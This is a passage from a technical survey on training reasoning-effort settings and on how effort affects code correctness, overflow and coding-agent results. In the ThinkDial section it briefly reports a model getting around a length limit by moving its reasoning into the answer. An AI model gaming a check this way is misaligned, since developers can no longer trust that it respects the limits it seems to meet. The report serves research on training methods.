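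A fixed penalty per token can teach a model to give up on hard problems. If the shortest correct solution takes 30,000 tokens, its reward at low effort is 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, while giving up immediately earns about 0. Kleinman and colleagues raise this objection to both fixed penalties and fixed token limits. A limit that suits a well-trained model may also be too tight early in training, when the model needs more tokens to find any solution.

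Their solution, e1, sets a length limit based on the model's own correct attempts. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and the software multiplies the average length of the correct attempts by 2.5 and by the percentage in the prompt. A correct solution earns a reward only if it is shorter than this limit. If the correct attempts average 4,000 tokens, the limit is 2,000 at 20% effort and 10,000 at 100%. If no attempt is correct, there is no limit, and the model can explore freely. The limit falls as the model's correct solutions become shorter.

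On mathematics, e1's traces were about a third as long as the original model's, and its accuracy was the same or higher. In one test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, e1 spent only about 20% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems. The control also worked on questions about law, science and general knowledge, though e1 was less accurate than the original model on the last two. None of these tests involved programming.

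*ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete recipe for training a model with three reasoning settings, starting with supervised fine-tuning. To make examples for the medium and low settings, the researchers cut reasoning traces to about 50% and 25% of their original length, had a model write a new answer from what was left, and kept only the examples with a correct answer. NVIDIA instead kept the original answers in its shortened examples, so some of those answers may depend on reasoning that was removed.

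He and colleagues then trained the model for accuracy alone, and after that with a bonus or penalty for length:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

He and colleagues score each response to a problem by its length, giving the shortest 0.5 and the longest −0.5. They multiply this score by 0 at high effort, 0.5 at medium and 1 at low, then add it to the reward for correctness. At low effort, the shortest correct response therefore earns 1.5 and the longest 0.5, while at high effort both earn 1. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but cannot gain any for being short, which removes the incentive to guess quickly.

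Setting the weight to exactly zero at high effort matters because the training method subtracts the problem's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. If every attempt at an easy problem is correct, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the spread makes a tiny difference count as much as a large one. In the example above, the gap of 0.04 at high effort would push the model towards short answers as strongly as the gap of 0.44 at low effort.

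During training, the model also got around the length limit by shortening its trace and continuing to reason in the answer, partly because of the heavily shortened training examples. He and colleagues then added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and subtracted 0.5 if it did. They report that the finished model used 50% fewer tokens at medium effort, with a performance loss of less than 10%, and 75% fewer at low effort, with a loss of less than 15%. The model had 32 billion parameters, and its reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

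### Published recipes for larger models

The developers of several large open-weight models have also described how they control reasoning depth. The table draws on DeepSeek's report, on Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), and on Raschka's account of the reports for the other three models:

| Model | What a developer can set | How training affects length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Non-think, high or max | Each mode has its own length penalty and context window |
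| Kimi K3 | Low, high or max | Each level has its own token budget |
| Inkling | A number from 0 to just below 1 | Each token costs more at low numbers |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Off, medium or regular | The model imitates medium-length traces, then trains with length adjustments |
| Kimi K2.5 | Off or on | Training alternates between limited and unlimited length |

*DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for modes with different amounts of reasoning. Each mode has its own length penalty and context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can work with. The max mode has a larger window and a smaller penalty than the high mode. DeepSeek also trained specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then used more than ten of these models as teachers for a single student, the public model.

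The method for combining them is called on-policy distillation. The student writes a response to a problem, and at every position in that response, a teacher calculates how likely each possible next token is. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Because the student wrote the text, it learns what the teacher would do in situations that the student actually gets into, including those that follow its own mistakes. The quantity that training reduces is:

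loss = sum over all teachers of (weight of the teacher × KL(student ‖ teacher))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. DeepSeek says training the student this way avoids the performance loss that often occurs when developers merge the models' parameters directly or train one model on everything at once. Raschka notes that the report omits the exact length penalties and does not fully explain which teachers were responsible for which mode.

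On LiveCodeBench, the larger V4 model solved 56.8% of problems in the non-think mode, 89.8% in the high mode and 93.5% in the max mode. DeepSeek also gave the modes different context windows in this test (8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens, respectively), so the scores reflect both the training and the window size.

The abstract of the technical report for Kimi K3, *Kimi K3* (2026), which came out in July 2026, says that Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning at several effort levels for general tasks, agents and coding. According to Raschka, Moonshot AI first estimated a token budget for each training problem. It trained a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then lowered the budget to train the high-effort and low-effort versions. Doing this in all three areas produced nine specialists, which Moonshot AI combined by on-policy distillation.

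On simple tasks with a checkable answer, Moonshot AI gives a correct response a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, but any response that exceeds the budget gets −1, even if it is correct. A model that is close to its limit and unsure of its program is therefore better off submitting it than continuing. This encourages the model to stop on time without a cut-off, but it may also encourage it to submit doubtful code at low effort. The rewards for agents work differently. K3 initially ran at max effort by default, and Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the low and high modes in later updates.

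Moonshot AI wanted Kimi K2.5 to reason concisely on problems it can already solve, without losing the ability to reason for a long time on harder ones. *Kimi K2.5* reports that models trained under strict token budgets tend to keep their reasoning short even when they later have more tokens available. Its training method, Toggle, alternates between two phases, switching after a fixed number of training steps. In the limited phase, if the model already solves a problem often enough, a correct solution earns the reward only if it fits the budget for that problem. In the unlimited phase, any correct solution earns the reward, up to the normal maximum length.

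Toggle bases each budget on the lengths of the model's own correct solutions at the start of training. Suppose a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, using 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 15,000 tokens. If Moonshot AI chose the middle value, the budget would be 5,000 tokens. A correct 8,000-token solution would then get no reward in the limited phase and the full reward in the unlimited one.

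When Moonshot AI tested Toggle on an earlier model, K2 Thinking, the model produced 25 to 30% fewer tokens with almost no loss in performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Toggle does not give users a setting for how long the model reasons. Both phases train the same model, and Kimi K2.5's switch between thinking and instant mode is separate from Toggle.

Inkling replaces named levels with a continuous scale of effort values, with a default of 0.9. During reinforcement learning, each problem came with a system message that stated an effort value, and the penalty for each token depended on that value. This is close to the generic reward above, though Raschka inferred the formula because Thinking Machines Lab has not published it. A continuous scale lets developers try many values on their own tasks, and *thinking effort*, Thinking Machines' guide to training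 with Inkling, recommends doing so before creating training data.

Even for Inkling, most software offers named reasoning levels instead of numbers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists seven, from "none" to "max". Thinking Machines warns that named levels in other interfaces may correspond to different numbers, so Inkling may reason for different amounts at "medium" in two programs.

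According to Raschka, NVIDIA created the medium mode of Nemotron 3 Ultra partly by fine-tuning the model on examples that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had generated at medium effort. About 2.5% of the prompts in the later reinforcement learning also used the medium mode, with rewards that took length into account.

These reports do not show which recipe works best, because the models differ in size, training data and purpose, and no developer has published a comparison of the recipes on the same starting model. Among the smaller experiments, the results of Kleinman and colleagues suggest that a limit should adapt to each problem, and the reasoning leaks in ThinkDial show that developers should measure the answer as well as the trace.

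Much less is public about the leading commercial models. OpenAI has not explained how it trains its effort settings. In its gpt-oss models, a line in the system message sets the effort level. In July 2026, Raschka assumed that GPT-5.6 worked in a similar way and that OpenAI had combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Developers using current models see only the named levels, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Because each company trains its own levels, "high" on one model may involve far more work than "high" on another.

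### What effort governs in a coding agent

In a coding agent, an effort setting affects more than the reasoning trace. Hallie (2026), who works on the team that develops Anthropic's coding agent, explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the software sends the effort level to the model with each request. The model has learned in training how to behave at each level. Its parameters stay the same, so a higher level does not give it any new knowledge.

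The agent's output consists of reasoning, tool calls and messages to the user. The model generates all three as ordinary output tokens, and Anthropic bills them at the same rate. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests, checks its work more often and gets further through a task before reporting back. At lower effort, it is more likely to ask the user for missing information than to use tokens finding it.

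Effort also affects how much evidence the model gathers before it treats a task as finished. In Hallie's example, a debugging plan lists three possible causes. If the first check finds the bug, Claude may skip the other two and tell the user so. At a higher effort setting, it is more likely to investigate the other causes or verify the fix.

Hallie says that higher effort generally does not add unnecessary work on simple tasks, because Anthropic watches for overthinking during training. The test of Claude Opus 5 in the previous section casts some doubt on this, because the cost rose almost fivefold with no gain in the score.

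Effort does not limit the number of tokens either. The only hard cap for Claude is a maximum length for each response, which a developer sets separately. When a response reaches it, the output breaks off, possibly in the middle of a line of code. This is cruder than the cut-off in Qwen3, where the software closes the trace and lets the model answer. Because the cap applies to each response, an agent that makes 50 calls with a cap of 8,000 tokens could still generate 400,000. Anthropic also offers task budgets, which the model has learned to treat as guidance, so it tries to wrap up the task as it approaches the limit.

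Developers of agents also have to decide whether to keep old reasoning. GLM-5 can reason before every tool call, and the software can keep the earlier traces for later turns. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the previous version, V3.2, discarded its reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so in a long job it had to work out the state of the problem again. V4 keeps all its reasoning in conversations that involve tools, but still discards old traces in ordinary chats, where they are less useful. Keeping the traces saves repeated reasoning, but the longer history makes every call more expensive.

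Some scaffolds pass the result of a command to the model as if the user had typed it. DeepSeek V4 may then treat the job as an ordinary chat and lose its earlier reasoning after every command. For such scaffolds, DeepSeek recommends using the model without reasoning.

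## When does reasoning make a single program more likely to be correct?

Switches, cut-offs and effort settings are only useful if the amount of reasoning affects whether the code works. The simplest case to study is a single attempt, where the model receives a task, writes one program or one repair, and never sees the result of running it. Huang and colleagues (October 2026) and Twist and colleagues (November 2026) measured this case in open-weight models, mostly from 2025. There are fewer results for the strongest current models, which can behave differently.

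### Turning reasoning on in one model

Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B's on/off switch to compare the two settings on 866 Python tasks from three sets:

- HumanEval Pro (164 tasks): the model writes a short function, then a second function that solves a harder problem by calling the first.
- MBPP Pro (374 tasks): the tasks have the same two-part form.
- BugsInPy (328 tasks): the model sees a faulty function from a real open-source project, with the code of a failing test where available, and writes a corrected function. The repair counts only if it passes the project's tests for that bug.

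They ran each task five times with reasoning and five times without, and averaged the results:

| Tasks | Solved without reasoning | Solved with reasoning | Runs with a significant gain | Median trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 | 3,318 tokens |
| MBPP Pro | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 | 2,221 tokens |
| BugsInPy | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 | 3,469 tokens |

The fourth column comes from the exact McNemar test, which compares the two settings task by task within a run. The test excludes tasks that the model solved in both settings or neither, because they don't help show which setting is better. It counts the tasks solved only with reasoning and those solved only without it. If reasoning had no effect, each of these tasks would be equally likely to be in either group, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability that coin tosses would produce a split at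 least as uneven as the real one. Researchers usually call a result significant if that probability is below 5%.

HumanEval Pro has 164 tasks, which is barely enough to detect a gain of nine tasks, or 5.5 percentage points, in one run. Suppose a model with reasoning solves 12 tasks that it fails without reasoning, but fails 3 that it otherwise solves. Coin tosses would give a split this uneven 3.5% of the time, so the gain is significant at the 5% level. If the split is 14 to 5, the net gain is the same, but the chance is 6.4% and the gain is not significant. Only two of five runs on HumanEval Pro showed a significant gain, but reasoning came out ahead in all five and the 95% confidence interval for the average gain was 2.3 to 8.5 points, so the benefit is probably real.

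The evidence for MBPP Pro is weaker. The interval runs from −0.8 to 3.6 points, and the model did worse with reasoning in one of the five runs. On BugsInPy, reasoning more than doubled the success rate, but only from 11 or 12 of 328 bugs to about 26, so a programmer would still have to reject more than nine out of ten repairs.

Huang and colleagues also tested three models that always reason. On HumanEval Pro, these models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning all scored between 76.0% and 77.1%, although Qwen3-32B's median trace was about a third longer than the others'. On MBPP Pro, a model with 70 billion parameters scored 65.7% with reasoning, less than Qwen3-32B scored without it. The models differ in their training as well as their traces, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it does show that a longer trace doesn't reliably indicate a better model.

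### What the traces contain

Huang and colleagues divided 104 reasoning traces into 3,943 passages and labelled each by its main purpose. When writing new functions, the models spent 43.0% of the passages choosing or planning a method, 34.3% checking a possible solution and 17.1% working out what the task meant. They often alternated between planning and checking, and when they moved on from a check, they returned to planning 60% of the time.

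In bug fixing, by contrast, 46.1% of the passages tried to locate or explain the fault, 37.1% planned a repair, and only 4.8% checked one. After planning a repair, the models often returned to the diagnosis. A longer bug-fixing trace therefore tends to contain more theories about the fault, which the model cannot test because it cannot run the code.

The sample left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens to keep the work manageable, so it would not have included the 7,430-token trace for the closest-numbers task. The labels also involved judgement, and the two main annotators chose the same label for 68.6% of the passages before discussing their disagreements.

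### Could the model have stopped halfway?

Huang and colleagues next tested how much of a finished trace is necessary. They stored one trace per task from each of the four reasoning models and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length. They then gave the task and the shortened trace to Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, which wrote the program. Writing a new answer can change the result even if nothing is missing from the trace, so for comparison the same model also wrote a program from each full trace. These were the scores with Qwen3-32B's own traces:

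| Share of the trace kept | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro | BugsInPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 72.0% | 67.9% | 6.8% |
| First 50% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 7.7% |
| First 75% | 76.2% | 69.3% | 8.7% |
| All | 76.8% | 70.1% | 7.7% |

Keeping only the first half of each reasoning trace caused no significant loss for any of the four models on any of the three sets. This suggests that much of the text in the traces is unnecessary for the final program, but it does not show that cutting it is harmless. On the two sets of function-writing tasks, the half-length traces scored lower in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 3.1 points. Because the study ran 180 tests, it used a stricter significance threshold for each one to limit false positives. Even a fall from 79.3% to 72.4% on HumanEval Pro, when only a quarter of each QwQ-32B trace was kept, did not count as significant.

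Qwen3-32B averaged 71.1% on HumanEval Pro with reasoning off, about 74% with half of a reasoning trace and about 77% with the full trace. The first half of the trace therefore brought about half of the benefit, but this comparison is rough because the scores come from separate runs.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model could have stopped halfway while it was working, because nobody knows where the middle of a trace is until it ends. If one trace runs to 2,000 tokens and another to 8,000, their halfway points are at 1,000 and 4,000. A program that stopped both at token 1,000 would keep half of the first trace but only an eighth of the second.

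Qwen3-32B with reasoning off wrote all the new programs, including those based on other models' traces. A model interrupted during its own reasoning might write a worse program or continue reasoning in its answer. The experiment also saved no reasoning tokens, since the original model had already generated the full trace. The result is most directly useful for systems that pass a stored trace from one model to another, where a shorter trace lowers input costs.

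Neither of two rules that cut the trace according to its content consistently beat keeping the first half. One was based on repeated phrases and removed only 2.2 to 6.4% of each trace on the function-writing tasks. The other cut the trace shortly after the first complete function appeared. It removed 31 to 46%, but its effect on accuracy varied from model to model. Rules that decide when to stop during generation need separate tests.

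### How often does reasoning leave no room for code?

Twist and colleagues measured how often overflow occurs in seven open-weight models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model could generate at most 32,000 tokens per task. If r is the reasoning trace, a is the answer and B is the output limit, overflow means that:

length(r) = B and length(a) = 0

The researchers counted an overflow whenever a model reached the limit without generating the token that ends its reasoning, so a trace of 31,000 tokens followed by a program is not an overflow. They did not search unfinished traces for usable code.

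They gave the models six kinds of task, two of which come from a test called CRUXEval:

| Tasks | Number | What the model has to do | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus | 542 | Write a short function | Rare for most models |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | Write a practical program using libraries | Generally lower than on contest problems |
| LiveCodeBench | 342 | Solve a recent contest problem | Frequent for several models |
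| CodeContests | 165 | Solve a difficult contest problem | Frequent for several models |
| CRUX-Output | 800 | Predict what a short function returns | Low for most models |
| CRUX-Input | 800 | Find an input that gives a certain result | High for three models |

More than half of the responses overflowed for several combinations of model and task set. Even on the short functions of EvalPlus, NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of tasks, while the larger Qwen models almost never did. Among the three Qwen3 models, larger ones overflowed less, and the 32-billion-parameter version rarely overflowed outside the contest problems.

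Overflow can happen even when the answer is short. On CRUXEval, where an answer may be a single number or a short list, three of the models often ran out of tokens while looking for a suitable input. This may be because finding an input means working backwards through many possibilities with no obvious point to stop, whereas a model can predict a result by following the code line by line.

Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the overflowed responses contained a loop, in which the model kept repeating the same passage. To detect loops, they took the last 64 characters of each trace, found where those characters had appeared before, and checked how far back the same passage kept repeating. They counted a loop only if the repeated text covered at least 2,000 characters and at least three full cycles. Among traces of more than 16,000 tokens that still led to an answer, 99% contained no loop.

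The 94% figure may be higher than in everyday use, because the models always picked the most probable next token. Once such a model begins to repeat a passage, there is no randomness to break the loop. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) also reports loops with this method in Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, and used random sampling instead. Even with random sampling, the model reached a limit of 16,384 tokens before finishing 15 of 20 LiveCodeBench problems. It solved the five it finished. With reasoning turned off, it still reasoned at length in its answer and reached a lower limit of 4,096 tokens about half the time.

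### Gains on hard problems

Twist and colleagues also ran every model with reasoning off. Qwen3-32B gained 25 percentage points from reasoning on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests, far more than the five points that Huang and colleagues measured on HumanEval Pro. The Qwen models gained 34 points on average on the two CRUXEval sets, which mostly require following or reversing code that someone else wrote. On EvalPlus and BigCodeBench, neither reasoning on nor reasoning off was consistently better across the seven models.

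For models that often overflowed, reasoning could even lower the score. OLMo3-7B did as well or better without reasoning on several sets of tasks. In a hypothetical example, a model using reasoning overflows on 40% of tasks, leaving no program that could pass the tests, and solves half of the others, so it scores 30%. If the same model scores 35% without reasoning, it does better with reasoning off, even though reasoning may produce better programs whenever it finishes.

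In that situation, the useful change is to make the model stop reasoning in time. Twist and colleagues first tried adding four different instructions to the prompt. Three were to reason briefly, to use at most 8,000 reasoning tokens, and to consider only a few aspects of the task, such as inputs, edge cases and design choices. The fourth was to plan first, with no request for brevity.

The effects varied widely. The instruction about aspects cut Qwen3-8B's average overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% and left its accuracy about the same. But Qwen3-32B, which rarely overflowed to begin with, lost 17 to 19 points of accuracy when it received that instruction or the one asking for brief reasoning. OpenReason-7B overflowed more often with all four instructions. The stated limit also had little effect on trace length, except in OLMo3-7B, where the share of traces longer than 8,000 tokens fell from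 36% to 22%.

Prompts that ask for more reasoning can also have uneven effects. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested two commercial models on 315 contest problems, once asking for the program alone and once telling the model to reason step by step first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 196 problems without the instruction and 200 with it, while the older GPT-4o dropped from 145 to 116. These results compare prompts, not effort settings.

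### Stopping at a fixed limit

Hard cut-offs gave more reliable control. Twist and colleagues tried eight limits on the reasoning trace, from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000. The program had to fit in the rest of the 32,000 tokens.

For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off. CodeReason-7B, which NVIDIA trained specifically for code, benefited most from a limit on reasoning. Its average pass@1 was almost 20 points higher with a moderate limit than with unlimited reasoning. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also beat their usual scores at a suitable limit, while the larger Qwen models matched or slightly exceeded theirs. OpenReason-7B did best with a limit of zero reasoning tokens.

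The best limit also depended on the task. On the harder programming problems, the two larger Qwen models and both NVIDIA models generally did better with more reasoning, often up to the higher limits. On CRUXEval, the Qwen models made most of their gains within a few thousand tokens.

Cut-offs also reduced the number of tokens used per correct answer. Llama-R1-8B used about 300,000 with unlimited reasoning and 61,000 with its best limit. The first number seems too high, because a model that used about 15,000 tokens per task and solved about 29% of the tasks would use only about 52,000 per correct answer. Twist and colleagues calculated the measure separately for each of the six sets and averaged the results, so a set on which the model solved almost nothing could raise the average enormously. The average length of a response is a better guide to what a user would save across a mixture of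 tasks, and it fell by about half, from 15,000 tokens to 7,900.

These are best-case results, because the researchers chose each model's best limit after seeing all the scores. The highest of eight scores is likely to include some luck. A developer would have to choose a limit on one set of tasks, then check that it still helps on new ones.

### Task difficulty and model strength

Qwen3-32B gained one to five points from reasoning in one study and up to 30 in the other, probably mostly because the tasks differed. A model can often write a short function directly, but it usually has to find an algorithm before it can solve a contest problem. Twist and colleagues found no consistent benefit on their own short functions either, so their results agree with those of Huang and colleagues where the tasks are most alike.

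Reasoning raises the score only on tasks that a model fails when it writes code directly but can solve with more work. It makes little difference when nearly all the tasks are easy for the model or nearly all are too hard. For Qwen3-32B, nearly all of BugsInPy seems too hard. The model saw only part of each project and could not run its repair, so it may have lacked information it needed. Huang and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their experiment which part of the repair process caused the low scores.

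Difficulty only partly explains how much reasoning helps. Qwen3-32B failed almost a third of the MBPP Pro tasks without reasoning, yet turning reasoning on helped very little. Developers therefore can't predict the gain from a model's score without reasoning alone. They have to test the model with and without reasoning on similar tasks.

A model also has to be strong enough to use its reasoning and finish it. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) compares models trained to answer directly with versions trained to reason, using recent LiveCodeBench problems:

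| Model | Direct version | Reasoning version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest-Coder-V1, 7 billion parameters | 24.6% | 36.6% | 12.0 points |
| IQuest-Coder-V1, 14 billion parameters | 40.0% | 66.3% | 26.3 points |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 51.8% | 74.1% | 22.3 points |

The gap was more than twice as large for the 14-billion-parameter model as for the smaller one. It did not grow further for the largest model, which started from a higher score. Each row compares two separately trained models, so the differences may include other effects of the training.

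Both main studies have limits. Huang and colleagues compressed their models to 4 bits per parameter to fit them on one graphics card, which can affect accuracy and the length of the traces. Twist and colleagues ran each task only once in each setting. Some of the function-writing tasks are also old enough that their solutions may have appeared in the training data. A model that has memorized a solution gains less from reasoning, which would make reasoning look less useful than it is on new work. Neither study tested a model larger than 70 billion parameters or a leading commercial one.

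### Results for larger and stronger models

Many of these older tasks are now too easy to show a difference. In *VeriContest* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs for at least 95.8% of the problems at every level of difficulty, including contest problems rated up to 1900 on Codeforces. The study did not compare effort settings, but no setting could have raised these scores by more than about four percentage points.

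On harder contest problems, large open-weight models show the same kind of gain as Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek's larger V4 model scored 33 points higher on LiveCodeBench in its high reasoning mode than without reasoning, and its max mode added fewer than four more. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the smaller V4-Flash improved similarly, from 55.2% without reasoning to 88.4% in high mode and 91.6% in max. Most of the improvement came from turning reasoning on, though the larger context windows may have contributed.

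The step from high to max helped more on Codeforces, where DeepSeek used 114 problems from the site's most difficult contests. The larger model's rating rose 287 points, from 2919 to 3206, and the smaller model's rose from 2816 to 3052. Under the rating formula, a competitor who is 287 points ahead should win about 84% of the time. Extra reasoning can therefore still help on the hardest problems after the score on a more ordinary test has nearly levelled off.

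*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shows in more detail how the gains shrink. The model accepts effort values from 1 to 100. Raising the value from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. Values between 60 and 80 achieved most of the accuracy of the maximum with less than half of its tokens, and DeepSeek's public "high" setting corresponds to 75. Only one of the eight tests, LiveCodeBench, involves programming, so the exact numbers may not apply to code.

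Among studies of leading commercial models, *3DCodeEdit* (2026) is the most comparable to the small-model studies. In each task, a model receives a program that builds a three-dimensional object, such as a chair, along with a requested change. The model has one attempt to return the complete edited program and cannot see the object. Another model compares images of the original and edited objects against a checklist, and the edit succeeds only if it passes every item. This judge agreed with a person on 90.4% of checklist items in a sample.

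The comparison of effort settings used 312 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, succeeded on 59.9% at low effort and 67.6% at medium. The difference depended heavily on the type of edit:

| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Change one property of a part | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| Build a scene around the object | 53.8% | 76.9% |
| All six types of edit | 59.9% | 67.6% |

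There were 52 tasks of each type, so medium effort solved one more of the simple edits and twelve more of the scenes. As with the smaller models, reasoning adds little when the model already succeeds almost every time, and a lot when the task is difficult but solvable.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same month, improved less steadily with effort. It succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks at low effort, 64.7% at medium and 74.7% at its best setting. The drop from low to medium is seven tasks out of 312, which could easily be chance, but the rise to 74.7% is larger. A developer who had tried only low and medium would have concluded that more effort didn't help this model.

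Other tasks remain too hard for extra reasoning to help much. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex one attempt at each of 2,284 machine-checked proofs that low-level code behaves correctly. The model completed 101 proofs (4.4%) at medium effort and 121 (5.3%) at high effort. About two thirds of its answers failed before the check because they were not valid code for the proof system, and high effort only raised the number of valid answers from 743 to 766. As with the small models on BugsInPy, the relative gain was sizeable, at about 20%, but the model still failed almost every time.

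Strong models can also reach the output limit before they finish. In a pilot test of 24 tasks for *3DCodeEdit*, this happened to the Claude models on up to 54% of the tasks at maximum effort. The cause may differ from that in the small models. The model must return the whole program, and the original programs have a median length of 440 lines, so a response can also break off partway through the code. The edit fails in either case, and a developer who raises the effort setting for a long program may have to raise the output limit as well.

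## What does a higher effort setting change in a coding agent?

A coding agent can run its code to check whether it works, while a model that writes a single program can only reason about it. If a function might fail on an empty list, the agent can reason about the function for a thousand tokens, or it can run the function on an empty list and check the result. Effort settings affect both reasoning and running code, so an agent may approach the same task quite differently at a higher setting.

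### Results from 2025

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting for four models, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21 of them. The abstract overstates this result when it says higher effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs", because the 21 include ties. Ties and losses together would make up at least half of the comparisons even if effort made no difference. The result therefore suggests that higher effort doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that higher effort reduces it.

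Only five of the nine benchmarks involved code. Two of these covered software issues and competition problems, and three covered scientific research. The other four were about searching the web or serving airline customers. The settings were also modest. The three Anthropic models ran either without reasoning or at "high", a budget of 4,096 tokens, which is less than Qwen3-32B used to find the two closest numbers in a list.

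*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how reasoning might hurt an agent. It defines overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. An overthinking agent may plan at length and do little, send a chain of commands without waiting to see whether the first one worked, or stop based on a predicted outcome it hasn't checked.

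"The Danger of Overthinking" tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 3,900 runs for overthinking on a scale from 0 to 10, without information on whether each run had succeeded. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores resolved fewer issues.

Overthinking in this sense is different from reasoning for a long time. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly lower average overthinking score at high effort than at low effort (2.43 compared with 2.77), and it resolved more of the issues (29.1% compared with 21.0%). When Cuadron and colleagues generated two solutions at low effort and kept the one with the lower overthinking score, o1 resolved 27.3%.

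How o1 called its tools mattered more than its effort setting. With its built-in format for tool calls, o1 at high effort resolved 47.7% of the issues, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Switching to this format raised o1's score on another test only from 36% to 41%, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The study shows that agents can reason too much and act too little, but not that a higher effort setting makes this more likely.

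### Success at each effort level

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published a comparison of eight newer models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Claude Sonnet 5 and four open-weight models. They tested the models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 issues from SWE-Bench Pro, four from each of 11 projects. For each model, they changed only the effort setting and kept the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. To save money, they ran each agent task once per setting and did not test the commercial models at the max level.

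The agents solved these shares of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The last column is extra-high effort for the commercial models and max for the others:

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |
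| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4% | – | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

All seven models with both low and high effort settings solved more tasks at high. At settings above high, four models improved again, two stayed level, and GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 solved fewer tasks. Each score's 95% confidence interval is roughly 14 to 21 points wide, so small differences between two scores could easily be due to chance.

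GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at high effort but 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort and failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest, so raising the effort can worsen the result on a particular task even when the average improves.

Chance may explain these reversals, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that a model solves 20 of the 89 tasks half the time, whatever the setting. With one run per setting, it would lose about five of them and gain about five others by chance when the effort goes up. For GPT-5.6-sol, the outcome changed on 13 tasks, eight in one direction and five in the other. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time, according to the McNemar test.

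Sun and colleagues also analysed public results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each effort setting. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it in at least one run at the lower setting and failed all four runs at the higher one. Each of the five models still lost at least one task with every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost twelve between high and extra-high, so the number of tasks it solved fell from 90 to 85.

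Four runs reduce the effect of chance but don't eliminate it. If a model solves a task on a quarter of its runs at both settings, it will still appear to lose that task about 22% of the time. Sun and colleagues say the losses occur at rates comparable to chance and do not call them real declines in ability.

Higher effort also helped a lot on long tasks in the DeepSWE data. With up to two attempts per task, GPT-5.6-sol solved 59.6% of tasks with both attempts at low effort and 79.9% with both at extra-high. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figures were 2.8% and 70.6%. A developer with many hard tasks can therefore expect an agent to solve more of them at higher effort, but can't count on higher effort to solve any particular one.

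The rules of the two main tests may have lowered the scores at high effort settings. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if the code passed, and the Terminal-Bench tasks had time limits. With more time or money, the agent might have solved some of the tasks it failed.

### Longer runs and more checking

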